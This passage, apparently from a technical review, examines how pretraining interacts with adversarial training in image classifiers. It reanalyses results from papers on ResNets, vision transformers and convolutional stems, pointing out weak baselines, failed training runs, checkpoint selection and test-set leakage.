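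After pretraining, they copied the first three blocks of the network into a ResNet-50 and gave the remaining layers random weights. Partial fine-tuning freezes the copied blocks and trains the later layers. Partial and full fine-tuning can each use clean or adversarial images, which makes four kinds of fine-tuning. With three kinds of pretraining (none, standard and adversarial), there are twelve combinations, and the main results cover eight. The other four combine partial fine-tuning with standard pretraining or no pretraining.

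Every fine-tuning run followed the same 100-epoch schedule, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 30 and 50. Adversarial fine-tuning used a ten-step PGD attack, and the final test used 20 steps on all 10,000 test images. The paper gives the bound as 8/225, presumably a misprint for 8/255. If the bound really was 8/225, about 9/255, all the robust scores would be slightly lower than those of other papers.

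Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full, clean | 94.24 / 0.00 | 94.24 / 0.00 | 94.24 / 0.00 |
| None | Full, adversarial | 84.72 / 47.22 | 84.72 / 47.22 | 84.72 / 47.22 |
| Standard | Full, clean | 95.09 / 0.00 | 95.45 / 0.00 | 93.93 / 0.00 |
| Standard | Full, adversarial | 85.56 / 50.42 | 86.66 / 50.95 | 85.18 / 50.94 |
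| Adversarial | Partial, clean | 78.93 / 6.30 | 86.83 / 18.22 | 80.47 / 2.68 |
| Adversarial | Partial, adversarial | 74.30 / 37.65 | 82.32 / 45.10 | 72.76 / 32.59 |
| Adversarial | Full, clean | 94.69 / 0.00 | 94.79 / 0.00 | 93.06 / 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Full, adversarial | 86.02 / 51.05 | 85.66 / 50.40 | 84.50 / 49.61 |

### Effects and interaction in the grid

The rows for full fine-tuning contain two complete two-by-two comparisons for each task, one for standard and one for adversarial pretraining. They give these effects on robust accuracy, in points:

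| Effect | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning, no pretraining | 47.22 | 47.22 | 47.22 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, after standard pretraining | 50.42 | 50.95 | 50.94 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, after adversarial pretraining | 51.05 | 50.40 | 49.61 |
| Either pretraining, with clean fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard pretraining, with adversarial fine-tuning | 3.20 | 3.73 | 3.72 |
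| Adversarial pretraining, with adversarial fine-tuning | 3.83 | 3.18 | 2.39 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning supplies most of the robustness, and the grid clearly supports this conclusion. For Selfie with adversarial pretraining, the Shapley split attributes 49.1 of the 51.05 points to adversarial fine-tuning and 1.9 to pretraining. Adversarial fine-tuning also lowers clean accuracy by between 8.6 and 9.5 points, whatever the pretraining.

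Because of the floor effect, the interactions of 2.39 to 3.83 points equal the gains from pretraining in the last two rows of the table.

Adversarial pretraining on Selfie gave the largest gain, 3.83 points, and also raised clean accuracy by 1.30 points. This is the paper's main result for a single task. The 3.83-point gain is more than five standard errors, too large to be explained by sampling error alone. Pretraining used no extra images, so extra data can't explain it either. The remaining possible explanations are the self-supervised task, the added computation, a better scale for the initial weights and, as discussed below, the choice of checkpoint.

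### Standard against adversarial pretraining

Adversarial pretraining scored 0.63 points higher than standard pretraining on Selfie, but 0.55 points lower on rotation and 1.33 points lower on jigsaw. Averaged over the three tasks, standard pretraining was 0.4 points ahead. The paper gives two scores for what appears to be the same jigsaw network with adversarial pretraining, 49.61% in the main grid and 48.83% in a later table. This unexplained gap of 0.78 points is larger than the difference between the two kinds of pretraining on Selfie or rotation.

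Chen and colleagues also replaced adversarial pretraining with random smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the images and needs no attack during training. The next table gives robust accuracy after full adversarial fine-tuning, with the epoch of the selected checkpoint in brackets.

| Pretraining | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.22% (99) | 47.22% (99) | 47.22% (99) | 47.22% |
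| Standard | 50.42% (60) | 50.95% (45) | 50.94% (46) | 50.77% |
| Random smoothing | 50.23% (48) | 51.25% (46) | 50.94% (46) | 50.81% |
| Adversarial | 51.05% (50) | 50.40% (46) | 49.61% (48) | 50.35% |

The jigsaw results for random smoothing and standard pretraining are identical, including the clean accuracy and the epoch, so one of them may be a copying error. Even without jigsaw, the three kinds of pretraining give very similar scores. Standard pretraining helps about as much as robust pretraining, so the gain probably doesn't depend on making the pretrained features robust. Chen and colleagues, however, read the smoothing results as confirmation that robust pretraining helps.

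The gain in robustness may not depend on a separate pretraining stage either. Chen and colleagues compared their network, which was pretrained on rotations, with an earlier method that adversarially trains one network to classify images and recognise rotations at the same time. The earlier method had 0.74 points more robust accuracy under PGD, the usual attack, but 1.97 points less clean accuracy. The pretrained network also did better, by 1.03 to 6.53 points, against twelve kinds of attack that neither method had trained on.

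#### Frozen layers

Adversarial pretraining matters more when the copied blocks stay frozen. When the other layers were fine-tuned on clean images, the networks kept 2.68% to 18.22% robust accuracy, all of which depends on the earlier adversarial training. When those layers were fine-tuned adversarially, adversarial pretraining scored 7.1 points higher than random smoothing on Selfie and 10.9 higher on rotation, but 1.3 lower on jigsaw.

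The grid has no frozen network with standard pretraining, which would show how much of this robustness comes from the layers that remain trainable. Davchev and colleagues ran that comparison in their transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. When they adversarially trained only the last block, the network scored 1.0% after standard pretraining and 39.1% after adversarial pretraining. When they adversarially fine-tuned all the weights, the gap was only 2.1 points. Their pretraining used different images from the target task, so these effect sizes may not apply to Chen and colleagues' networks.

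In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that the advantage of robust pretraining is less significant when every weight is then updated adversarially. They designed a pretraining method for networks where only a linear final layer is trained afterwards, on clean images. Under AutoAttack, it beat earlier self-supervised methods by 3.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.45 on CIFAR-100. But the method uses clusters of images as substitute labels, and in their experiments the features for the clustering came from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The method therefore used extra data indirectly, even though the robust network was trained only on CIFAR images.

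Fine-tuning also reduces differences in robustness between models with standard pretraining. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that self-supervised ImageNet models were generally more robust than supervised ones when only a linear layer was trained for the new task, but that fine-tuning narrowed the gap considerably.

### Fewer epochs of fine-tuning

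Chen and colleagues' other main conclusion is that robust pretraining mainly speeds up adversarial fine-tuning. Their selected checkpoints came from epochs 46 to 50 after adversarial pretraining and from epoch 99 without pretraining. But standard pretraining shortened fine-tuning nearly as much, with checkpoints from epochs 45, 46 and 60. Adversarial pretraining clearly shortened it further only on Selfie, by ten epochs.

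According to the text, these epoch counts mark the checkpoints with the best clean accuracy, but according to the summary figure's caption, they mark when each network reached its best robust accuracy. If the text is right, the baseline may have suffered from robust overfitting, which clean accuracy doesn't reveal. The baseline's checkpoint came almost 50 epochs after the last learning-rate cut, while most of the pretrained networks were selected at or before that cut.

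The shorter fine-tuning and the higher robust accuracy could then have the same cause. Pretraining may make clean accuracy peak earlier, so that this rule happens to select checkpoints from before the pretrained networks overfit. The from-scratch network of Rice and colleagues peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, which comes at epoch 30 in Chen and colleagues' schedule. A from-scratch baseline selected by robust accuracy might therefore be more robust than the reported one and as quick to train as the pretrained networks. Chen and colleagues report results for checkpoints selected by robust accuracy only in a supplement, although these make the fairer comparison.

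#### The cost of pretraining

The epoch counts cover only fine-tuning. Pretraining is a separate run, and the main paper doesn't give its length. Let E_p be the number of pretraining epochs and E_f the number of fine-tuning epochs, and suppose that an adversarial epoch costs k times as much as a clean one. Measured in clean epochs, the total costs are

$$C_{\text{none}} = 99k,\qquad C_{\text{standard}} = E_p + kE_f,\qquad C_{\text{adversarial}} = kE_p + kE_f.$$

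Adversarial pretraining saves computation only if E_p is less than 99 − E_f, which is 49 epochs for Selfie, 53 for rotation and 51 for jigsaw. Pretraining for 100 epochs would bring the total for Selfie to 150 adversarial epochs, about 50% more than training from random weights. Standard pretraining saves computation if E_p is less than k(99 − E_f). For a ten-step attack, k is around 10, so the limit is roughly 490 clean epochs for Selfie and more than 500 for the other two tasks.

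These limits are approximate, because an epoch of pretraining may not take exactly as long as an epoch of fine-tuning on the same kind of images. They still suggest that standard pretraining is the better way to save time, since it gives about the same robustness and each epoch takes far less time.

Adversarial pretraining becomes more attractive if many users share one pretrained network. With n target tasks, each task has to save only E_p/n epochs to offset the pretraining. If every task saved about 50 epochs, two or three tasks would offset a 100-epoch run. The main experiments don't test whether each task would save that much, because they pretrain and fine-tune on the same images. A fair estimate would also count the baseline's training only up to its best robust checkpoint, which would reduce the saving.

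### Adding images from CIFAR-10's own source

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the number of pretraining images. They drew new images of CIFAR-10's ten classes from 80 Million Tiny Images, the large collection of small pictures from which CIFAR-10's creators had selected their images. They pretrained adversarially on the new images, then fine-tuned adversarially on CIFAR-10.

| Pretraining images | Partial fine-tuning, clean / robust | Full fine-tuning, clean / robust | Checkpoint epoch, full fine-tuning |
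|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 65.65% / 30.00% | 85.29% / 49.64% | 42 |
| 50,000 | 66.87% / 30.42% | 85.26% / 49.66% | 61 |
| 150,000 | 67.73% / 30.24% | 85.18% / 50.61% | 55 |

Chen and colleagues say that clean and robust accuracy both grew steadily. The table supports this only for clean accuracy after partial fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, five times as many images raised robust accuracy by 0.97 points, about 1.4 standard errors, and clean accuracy fell slightly. Even the largest set did no better than pretraining on CIFAR-10 itself, which gave 51.05% with Selfie. If the number of pretraining epochs stayed the same, the larger sets also meant more weight updates, so the small gain may not come from the variety of images.

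This experiment can show what more pretraining images add, but it can't isolate the effect of initialisation. If the network pretrained on 150,000 images scores 3.39 points higher than the from-scratch baseline, the gain could come from its starting weights, from having seen more images of the kind used in the test, or from both. The extra images come from the same source as CIFAR-10 and show the same classes, so they resemble the test images far more closely than ImageNet photographs do. They could also include copies or near copies of test images, and there is no mention of a check for this in the main text.

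Extra images from this source can help without any pretraining. Rice and colleagues gained 6.5 points by adding such images directly to adversarial training, which is more than any gain from pretraining in Chen and colleagues' grid. A fair baseline for a network pretrained on these images would therefore use the same images, with machine-made labels, in its adversarial training. If the pretrained network still did better, pretraining would have made better use of the images.

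Leaderboard labels only partly identify this confound. RobustBench marks the adversarially pretrained ImageNet network as using extra data and Chen and colleagues' entry as using none, which fits their main design. But it also marks its top CIFAR-10 model as using no extra data, even though that model was trained on 300 million synthetic images. This is defensible if the image generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, but readers still have to check where the images came from.

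### Stronger attacks and baselines

Chen and colleagues obtained their highest robust accuracy, 54.64%, by averaging the predictions of three networks, one pretrained on each task. This is 3.59 points above the best single network and 7.42 points above the baseline, which is also a single network. Averaging might also help three networks trained from random weights, but the main results include no such ensemble, so the extra 3.59 points may not be due to pretraining. By the paper's count, the ensemble also took 144 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 99 epochs for the baseline.

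Combining the three tasks in a single pretraining run avoids this problem because it produces one network. When the loss included a term that encourages the attacks on the three tasks to differ, that network reached 52.22% robust accuracy, 1.17 points more than Selfie alone. Its clean accuracy fell to 83.00%, below the baseline's.

RobustBench lists the ensemble of three networks at 51.56% under AutoAttack, 3.08 points below the original figure. A drop of that size is ordinary for adversarial training and doesn't suggest severe gradient masking. The leaderboard doesn't include the single pretrained networks or Chen and colleagues' own baseline, so we can't tell from it whether the 3.83-point gain holds under the stronger attack.

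The benefit of pretraining looks even smaller against a stronger baseline. Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained network from the public Robustness library, which RobustBench lists as a ResNet-50 without extra data. Its reported robust accuracy was 53.29%, 6 points above Chen and colleagues' baseline and 2 above their best single pretrained network, though the attack settings may have differed. Under AutoAttack it scored 49.25%, only 2.3 points below the ensemble of three pretrained networks. If the Selfie network lost as much under AutoAttack as the ensemble did, it would score about 48%, below the library's network.

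Rice and colleagues' early-stopped ResNet-18, which is smaller than any network in the grid, reached 53.1% accuracy under a ten-step attack when trained from random weights. Pretraining might still add a few points to a baseline this strong. Finding out would require rerunning the full adversarial fine-tuning rows of the grid, selecting every checkpoint by robust accuracy on validation images, and testing all the networks with AutoAttack.

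## Vision transformers and convolutional stems: when the from-scratch run fails to train

Chen and colleagues' randomly initialised network was a weak baseline, but it did learn to resist attacks. Vision transformers often learn little from adversarial training unless they start from pretrained weights. The from-scratch score in a two-by-two comparison then comes from a failed training run, which makes the benefit of pretraining look larger than it is.

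### Patches and stems

A convolutional network slides small filters over a picture, so each of its early features depends on a few neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a picture 224 pixels square. It multiplies the pixel values in each patch by a learned matrix to get a list of numbers. Later layers use attention, which can combine information from any of the patches. A ViT builds in fewer assumptions about pictures than a convolutional network does, so it usually needs more data or a more elaborate training recipe.

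The stem turns pixels into lists of numbers. A standard ViT has a patch stem, which does this in one step, while a convolutional stem uses several layers of small, overlapping filters that shrink the picture gradually. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) linked the difficulty of training ViTs on clean images to the patch stem. With a convolutional stem, ViTs learned faster and were less sensitive to the learning rate and the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

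### A network that could not fit its training images

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares two adversarial training runs of a ViT-B (about 86 million weights) on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, one starting from random weights and the other from standard ImageNet pretraining. The run from random weights reached only about 30% robust accuracy on its own training images. Pretraining added about 20 points under PGD and about 16 under AutoAttack.

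The from-scratch ViT run was an optimisation failure. Unlike the convolutional networks that suffered from robust overfitting, the ViT with random initial weights did badly even on its training images. Too little capacity can't be the reason, because the same architecture fitted those images better when it started from ImageNet weights. Better weights therefore existed, but the from-scratch run didn't find them.

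Such a run gives only a lower bound for R₀₁, the score that adversarial training can reach from random weights. If better training would raise R₀₁ by d points, the defence's effect from random weights is d points larger than measured, while the effect of pretraining on the defended network and the interaction are both d points smaller. In this experiment, d could be most of the 16 points or almost none of them.

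Mo and colleagues conclude that ViTs need pretraining to fit the training data during adversarial training. Their evidence supports this for their own recipe, which normally runs for 40 epochs. They found no benefit from training for 80 epochs, but their networks start from pretrained weights by default, and a network with random weights may need the extra time. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images, worked slightly worse than pretraining on the usual 1.28 million. This suggests that the better starting point mattered more than the number of extra images.

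#### Failures with pretrained weights

Training can fail even when it starts from pretrained weights. The ViT variants in the next table all started from ImageNet weights, and each improved greatly after one change to the training procedure. The scores are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and random guessing would score 10%.

| Network | Change to training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
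| ViT-B | Gradient clipping | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| DeiT-S | Gradient clipping | 10.0% | 47.3% |
| Swin-B | SGD optimiser instead of AdamW | 10.0% | 46.9% |
| ConViT-S | Attention random dropping | 30.6% | 48.7% |

Gradient clipping limits the size of each gradient. Without it, the gradients exploded at the very beginning of training.

Mo and colleagues propose attention random dropping to make ViTs more robust. The method weakens the attack in the early epochs by ignoring the gradients through randomly chosen attention layers when it generates adversarial examples, then phases this out. It raised ConViT-S's robust accuracy by 18.1 points but ViT-B's by only 0.6. ConViT-S's clean accuracy was 84.1% with the method and just 54.0% without it, so most of the 18 points probably came from rescuing a run that had failed to train. Another way of making early training easier might have done the same.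 An ablation on ConViT-S alone would make the method appear to give a large gain in robustness, which most other architectures wouldn't get.

The choice of optimiser also matters in newer experiments. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 reached 12.1% robust accuracy with AdamW and 31.0% with SGD. A researcher who had tried only AdamW might have concluded that the architecture was unsuitable.

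*SORA* (2026) notes that ViTs generally do worse than convolutional networks on small datasets, so researchers have good reason to give them pretrained weights. But this can confound comparisons between architectures. For example, in *Ignition Phase* (2025), the convolutional networks start from random weights, while the ViT starts from weights that another group pretrained.

### Test images in the pretraining set

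Mo and colleagues also used Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Its second version pools ImageNet's training and validation images, shuffles them and splits them again. ImageNet pretraining therefore already includes many of the new validation images, with their correct labels. ImageNet has about 1,281 training images and 50 validation images per class, so if the shuffle was random and used all of them, about 96% of the new validation images come from the old training set.

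This leak can inflate the scores of pretrained networks but not those of networks that start from random weights, which weren't trained on the test images. In the two-by-two comparison, the inflation would look like a benefit of pretraining, and a stronger attack wouldn't reveal the mistake. Mo and colleagues avoided the problem by using the first version of Imagenette, which keeps ImageNet's original split. But their Imagenette scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests they used only 500 test images. If so, the standard error at 67% accuracy is about 2.1 points.

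Even the first version leaves the target classes in the pretraining data, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues ran an experiment with related classes removed. A network with ImageNet weights has already been trained on the same task with the same training images, so a gain on Imagenette may not carry over to new classes.

### A recipe borrowed from clean training

A poor training recipe can make a family of architectures look unsuitable for a defence. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) adversarially trained the transformer XCiT-S12 on ImageNet from random weights. They first used the usual recipe for clean training, which heavily alters the training images by blending them, pasting pieces of one into another, distorting their colours and shapes, and erasing parts. The network reached 28.70% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of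 4/255. A ResNet-50 from an earlier paper had reached 35.51%, although XCiT-S12 is more accurate than ResNet-50 after clean training (82.0% against 76.0%).

They then searched for better settings on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes and added three changes to the full training run one at a time:

| XCiT-S12 on ImageNet | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 28.70% |
| With the attack bound increased gradually over ten epochs | 29.36% |
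| With light augmentation as well | 38.78% |
| With ten times the weight decay as well | 41.78% |

With the same architecture and defence, XCiT's robust accuracy rose by 13.1 points, taking it from 6.8 points behind the ResNet to 6.3 ahead. The final comparison isn't quite fair either, because the ResNet's score came from another group and the search for better settings covered only transformers.

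Convolutional networks, like transformers, can fail to train at all. With the usual recipe, ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.08% on both clean and attacked images, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. With the light recipe, it reached 44.44% robust accuracy. The light recipe didn't suit every network, because its higher weight decay made another architecture, PoolFormer, collapse.

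Small details can also decide whether a run trains. An earlier group failed to train DeiT-S with the usual recipe, but Debenedetti and colleagues reached 32.70% with their own version of it. They suspect their run succeeded because its learning rate rose over ten epochs instead of five.

#### A from-scratch run that did train

In a CIFAR-10 comparison from the same paper, the from-scratch run was weak for a different reason. XCiT-S12 trained from random weights for 300 epochs and reached the scores in the first row. The pretrained network had been adversarially trained on ImageNet.

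| Training of XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 82.84% | 39.49% |
| From random weights, with added synthetic images | 80.01% | 47.88% |
| From robust ImageNet pretraining | 90.06% | 56.14% |

The first network's clean accuracy of almost 83% suggests that it learned the task. Adding synthetic images, without pretrained weights, closed 8.4 of the 16.7 points between it and the pretrained network, so a shortage of training data could explain about half of the gap. More images provide part of the same benefit as pretraining, though Debenedetti and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that small datasets need pretraining. The first network's robust accuracy on its training images would help show how much of the remaining gap came from poor optimisation.

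### Convolutional stems with and without pretraining

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) tests whether a convolutional stem makes adversarially trained networks more robust, starting from both random and pretrained weights. All the networks had adversarial training, so the stem takes the place of the defence in the two-by-two comparison. The paper reports enough scores to calculate the interaction between the stem and pretraining, and every score is well above zero, so there is no floor effect.

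The pretrained weights came from clean training on the same ImageNet-1k images used for adversarial training. Pretraining therefore added computation and a different starting point but no new images. Using weights from the larger ImageNet-21k instead changed robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

Singh and colleagues trained the networks for 50 epochs against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. They then ran AutoAttack on 5,000 images, using both this threat model and an ℓ2 bound of 2, which the networks hadn't trained against. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values, so a bound on it lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. The table gives all scores as percentages and the effect of the stem in percentage points.

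| Network and attack | Starting weights and augmentation | Patch stem | Convolutional stem | Effect of the stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 | Random, basic | 28.9 | 40.2 | 11.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 | Pretrained, basic | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 | Pretrained, heavy | 38.1 | 47.8 | 9.7 |
| ViT-S, ℓ∞ | Random, basic | 31.8 | 34.4 | 2.6 |
| ViT-S, ℓ∞ | Pretrained, basic | 39.1 | 44.3 | 5.2 |
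| ViT-S, ℓ∞ | Pretrained, heavy | 39.2 | 44.0 | 4.8 |

ConvNeXt-T normally has a patch stem with patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Replacing it with a two-layer convolutional stem adds only 0.1% to the number of weights, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain an 11-point gain.

#### The interactions

Subtracting the stem's effect from random weights from its effect from pretrained ones, with basic augmentation in both cases, gives

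$$I_{\text{ConvNeXt-T},\,\ell_2} = (42.4-42.4)-(40.2-28.9) = -11.3,$$

$$I_{\text{ViT-S},\,\ell_\infty} = (44.3-39.1)-(34.4-31.8) = +2.6.$$

For ConvNeXt-T, the gains from the stem and pretraining overlap. Either one alone raises ℓ2 robustness from 28.9% to just over 40%, but adding the stem to a pretrained network gains nothing. Whether the stem appears useful for ℓ2 robustness therefore depends on whether it is tested from random weights or from pretrained weights with basic augmentation. The Shapley split of the total 13.5-point gain assigns about 5.7 points to the stem and 7.9 to pretraining, which doesn't describe the stem's effect well in either case.

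For ViT-S, the stem helps twice as much with pretrained weights as with random ones. If it helped only by making training easier, as the research on clean images might suggest, pretraining should reduce its benefit. The positive interaction is weak evidence against that explanation. With 5,000 images, the standard error of either interaction is about 1.4 points if we treat the scores as independent, so the ViT-S interaction is less than two standard errors from zero, while the ConvNeXt-T interaction is about eight standard errors from zero. Each score also appears to come from a single training run, and variation between runs could easily account for the 2.6 points for ViT-S but probably not for the 11.3 for ConvNeXt-T.

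The results for all three architectures show that one interaction is a poor predictor of another. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S cuts images into 16 by 16 pixel patches like a ViT but processes them with convolutions. The effects are in points, and all runs use basic augmentation.

| Network and attack | Stem's effect, random weights | Stem's effect, pretrained weights | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
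| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, ℓ∞ | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| ViT-S, ℓ∞ | 2.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 | 11.3 | 0.0 | −11.3 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, ℓ2 | 19.2 | 7.9 | −11.3 |
| ViT-S, ℓ2 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 8.9 |

Under ℓ2 attacks, the interaction is strongly negative for the two convolutional networks and strongly positive for the transformer. Pretraining therefore replaces the stem for ConvNeXt-T but not for ViT-S.

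It would also be wrong for ConvNeXt-T with heavy augmentation, where the stem added 9.7 points even from pretrained weights. Heavy augmentation lowered the ℓ2 score by 4.3 points with the patch stem and raised it by 5.4 points with the convolutional stem. No change of scale can remove this interaction between stem and augmentation, because the two effects have opposite signs.

#### A hundred extra epochs

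The comparison from pretrained weights is flawed because only the networks with convolutional stems got extra training on clean images. Ready-made pretrained weights existed only for the patch-stem networks. For the convolutional-stem networks, Singh and colleagues therefore copied the weights for everything except the stem, gave the stem random weights, and trained the whole network on clean images for another 100 epochs before adversarial training. The stem's measured effect when starting from pretrained weights, and so its interaction with pretraining, may include the effect of those 100 epochs.

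Experiments on stem design provide a partial control. In these, the networks with a randomly initialised convolutional stem and otherwise pretrained weights went straight into adversarial training with heavy augmentation.

| Network and attack | Patch stem | Convolutional stem, no extra epochs | Convolutional stem, 100 extra epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, ℓ∞ | 46.5% | 46.2% | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 | 38.1% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
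| ViT-S, ℓ∞ | 39.2% | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, ℓ2 | 37.3% | 46.3% | 47.1% |

The extra epochs explain none of ConvNeXt-T's 9.7-point gain under ℓ2 attacks and only 0.7 of ViT-S's 4.8 points under ℓ∞ attacks. They could explain all of ConvNeXt-T's one-point gain under ℓ∞ attacks. But this control covers only heavy augmentation, and both interactions come from runs with basic augmentation, so the flaw might still affect the interactions. A complete control would give each patch-stem network a new random stem and the same 100 epochs of clean training.

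Singh and colleagues also tested the InternImage architecture, which comes with a convolutional stem. They replaced it with a patch stem and trained that version on clean images for 50 epochs, so in this test the patch stem got the extra training. The two versions tied at 47.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, and the convolutional stem led by only 1.3 points under ℓ2 attacks.

The benefit also depends on the stem's design. For ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional stem with seven-pixel-wide filters in its first layer scored 38.8% under ℓ2 attacks, barely above the patch stem, while three-pixel filters gave the 47.8% in the table. A patch stem can even help when it replaces a different kind of stem. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, gave a ResNet-50 a patch stem and raised its ℓ2 robustness from 16.7% to 35.4%. They started every version of the network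 from its own clean-trained model, which avoids giving only one stem extra clean training.

#### Short runs from random weights

The networks with random weights did learn, unlike Mo and colleagues' ViT-B, but 50 epochs with basic augmentation may have been too little training for them to reach their best accuracy. Singh and colleagues list results from other papers on the same 5,000 images, including a ViT-S that Debenedetti and colleagues trained from scratch for 110 epochs with the light recipe. It reached 37.9% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 31.8% for the 50-epoch run from random weights and 39.1% for the one from pretrained weights. Against this stronger baseline, the benefit of pretraining would fall from 7.3 points to 1.2.

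The difference is even larger for ConvNeXt-T under ℓ2 attacks. With an ordinary patch stem and the light recipe, it reached 45.3%, compared with 28.9% in the 50-epoch run. The convolutional stem's 11.3-point gain from random weights may therefore come partly from correcting a weakness of the short recipe. A convolutional stem might also improve on the 45.3%, but no one can tell from these results. The interaction of −11.3 holds for the recipe that produced it and could be much closer to zero, or even positive, with another.

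### An empty cell

Singh and colleagues also tried to train a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation, and the run failed. The two-by-two comparison between pretraining and augmentation therefore has only three scores. These are for ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem under ℓ∞ attacks:

| | Basic augmentation | Heavy augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.1% | Failed |
| Pretrained weights | 41.6% | 46.5% |

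These three scores show that pretraining added 4.5 points with basic augmentation, heavy augmentation added another 4.9 with pretrained weights, and the two together added 9.4. But the 4.5 and 4.9 figures depend on adding pretraining first. The Shapley split also needs the gains in the other order, which can't be calculated without the missing score for heavy augmentation from scratch.

If x is the score that a properly trained network would have in that cell, the interaction is

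$$I = 46.5 - 41.6 - x + 37.1 = 42.0 - x.$$

The interaction is positive if x is below 42.0% and negative if x is above it. Entering zero for the failed run would give an interaction of 42 points, which would reflect only the collapse in training. Leaving failed runs out of an average is also misleading, because the settings that fail are the hardest ones, and a method that often fails would be judged only on its successes.

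The failure is still a useful result if researchers report it separately, with the settings they tried and the number of runs that trained. It shows that pretraining made heavy augmentation usable with this recipe, but not that heavy augmentation always requires pretraining. Singh and colleagues mention another group that trained a larger transformer with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs, which left time for the learning rate to rise more slowly.

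Including the stem as a third factor would require results for eight combinations of settings, and the two that combine random weights with heavy augmentation are missing for ConvNeXt-T. We therefore can't tell whether the stem's 9.7-point gain with heavy augmentation depends on pretraining.

The missing cell also explains an apparent disagreement about augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues started from random weights and recommend light augmentation, because heavy augmentation harmed or destroyed their networks. Singh and colleagues started from pretrained ConvNeXts and recommend heavy augmentation, because it helped. Both recommendations can be right for the starting weights each group used.

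When one cell fails, researchers can often choose a setting in which all four networks train. Light augmentation would probably work here. ConvNeXt-T reached 44.4% with it from random weights, and a pretrained version with a convolutional stem reached 45.3%. The two runs differ in their stems, number of epochs and training attacks, so the 0.9-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But it suggests that pretraining adds much less to ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ robustness when the from-scratch network is trained with a suitable recipe.

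## Fine-tuning from robust and non-robust models: inherited and added robustness

A robust model that is adversarially fine-tuned has been trained against attacks twice, and its final robustness may come from either round. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, proposed a way to separate the two contributions. They fine-tuned a robust model on clean images and counted the remaining robustness as inherited, then fine-tuned the same model on adversarial images and counted the increase as added. By this measure, over 99% of one fully fine-tuned network's robust accuracy came from adversarial fine-tuning. But the same architecture scored 14 points lower when it started from standard weights, so robust pretraining contributed far more than this measure suggests.

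### Dividing the final score

Hua and colleagues used two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, with public weights from adversarial training on ImageNet at a bound of 4/255. They fine-tuned against a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255, chose checkpoints using validation images, and tested against a ten-step version of the attack at the same bound.

They compared full fine-tuning and linear probing with four methods that update a small part of the network as well as its final layer. Adapter inserts small trainable modules into every layer. LoRA learns a compact correction to some of the attention weights. Bias tuning changes only the constants that each layer adds to its outputs, and visual prompt tuning (VPT) gives every layer a few extra learned inputs.

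If R_clean and R_adv are the robust accuracies after clean and adversarial fine-tuning, the added share is

$$\frac{R_{\text{adv}}-R_{\text{clean}}}{R_{\text{adv}}}.$$

These are the results for Swin-B on Caltech256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects:

| Method | Robust accuracy, clean fine-tuning | Robust accuracy, adversarial fine-tuning | Added share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.16% | 49.13% | 99.7% |
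| Adapter | 3.90% | 52.73% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | 1.49% | 50.25% | 97.0% |
| Bias tuning | 0.79% | 52.43% | 98.5% |
| VPT | 11.50% | 53.07% | 78.3% |
| Linear probing | 47.10% | 54.47% | 13.5% |

All six networks started from the same robust weights, so the large differences in the added share come from the update method. Linear probing can't alter the pretrained features, while full fine-tuning on clean images can overwrite them. The share also varies with the task and the architecture. On CIFAR-10 it rises to 41% for linear probing with Swin-B, and on Caltech256 it falls to 83% for full fine-tuning with ViT-B.

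### Testing the division with standard weights

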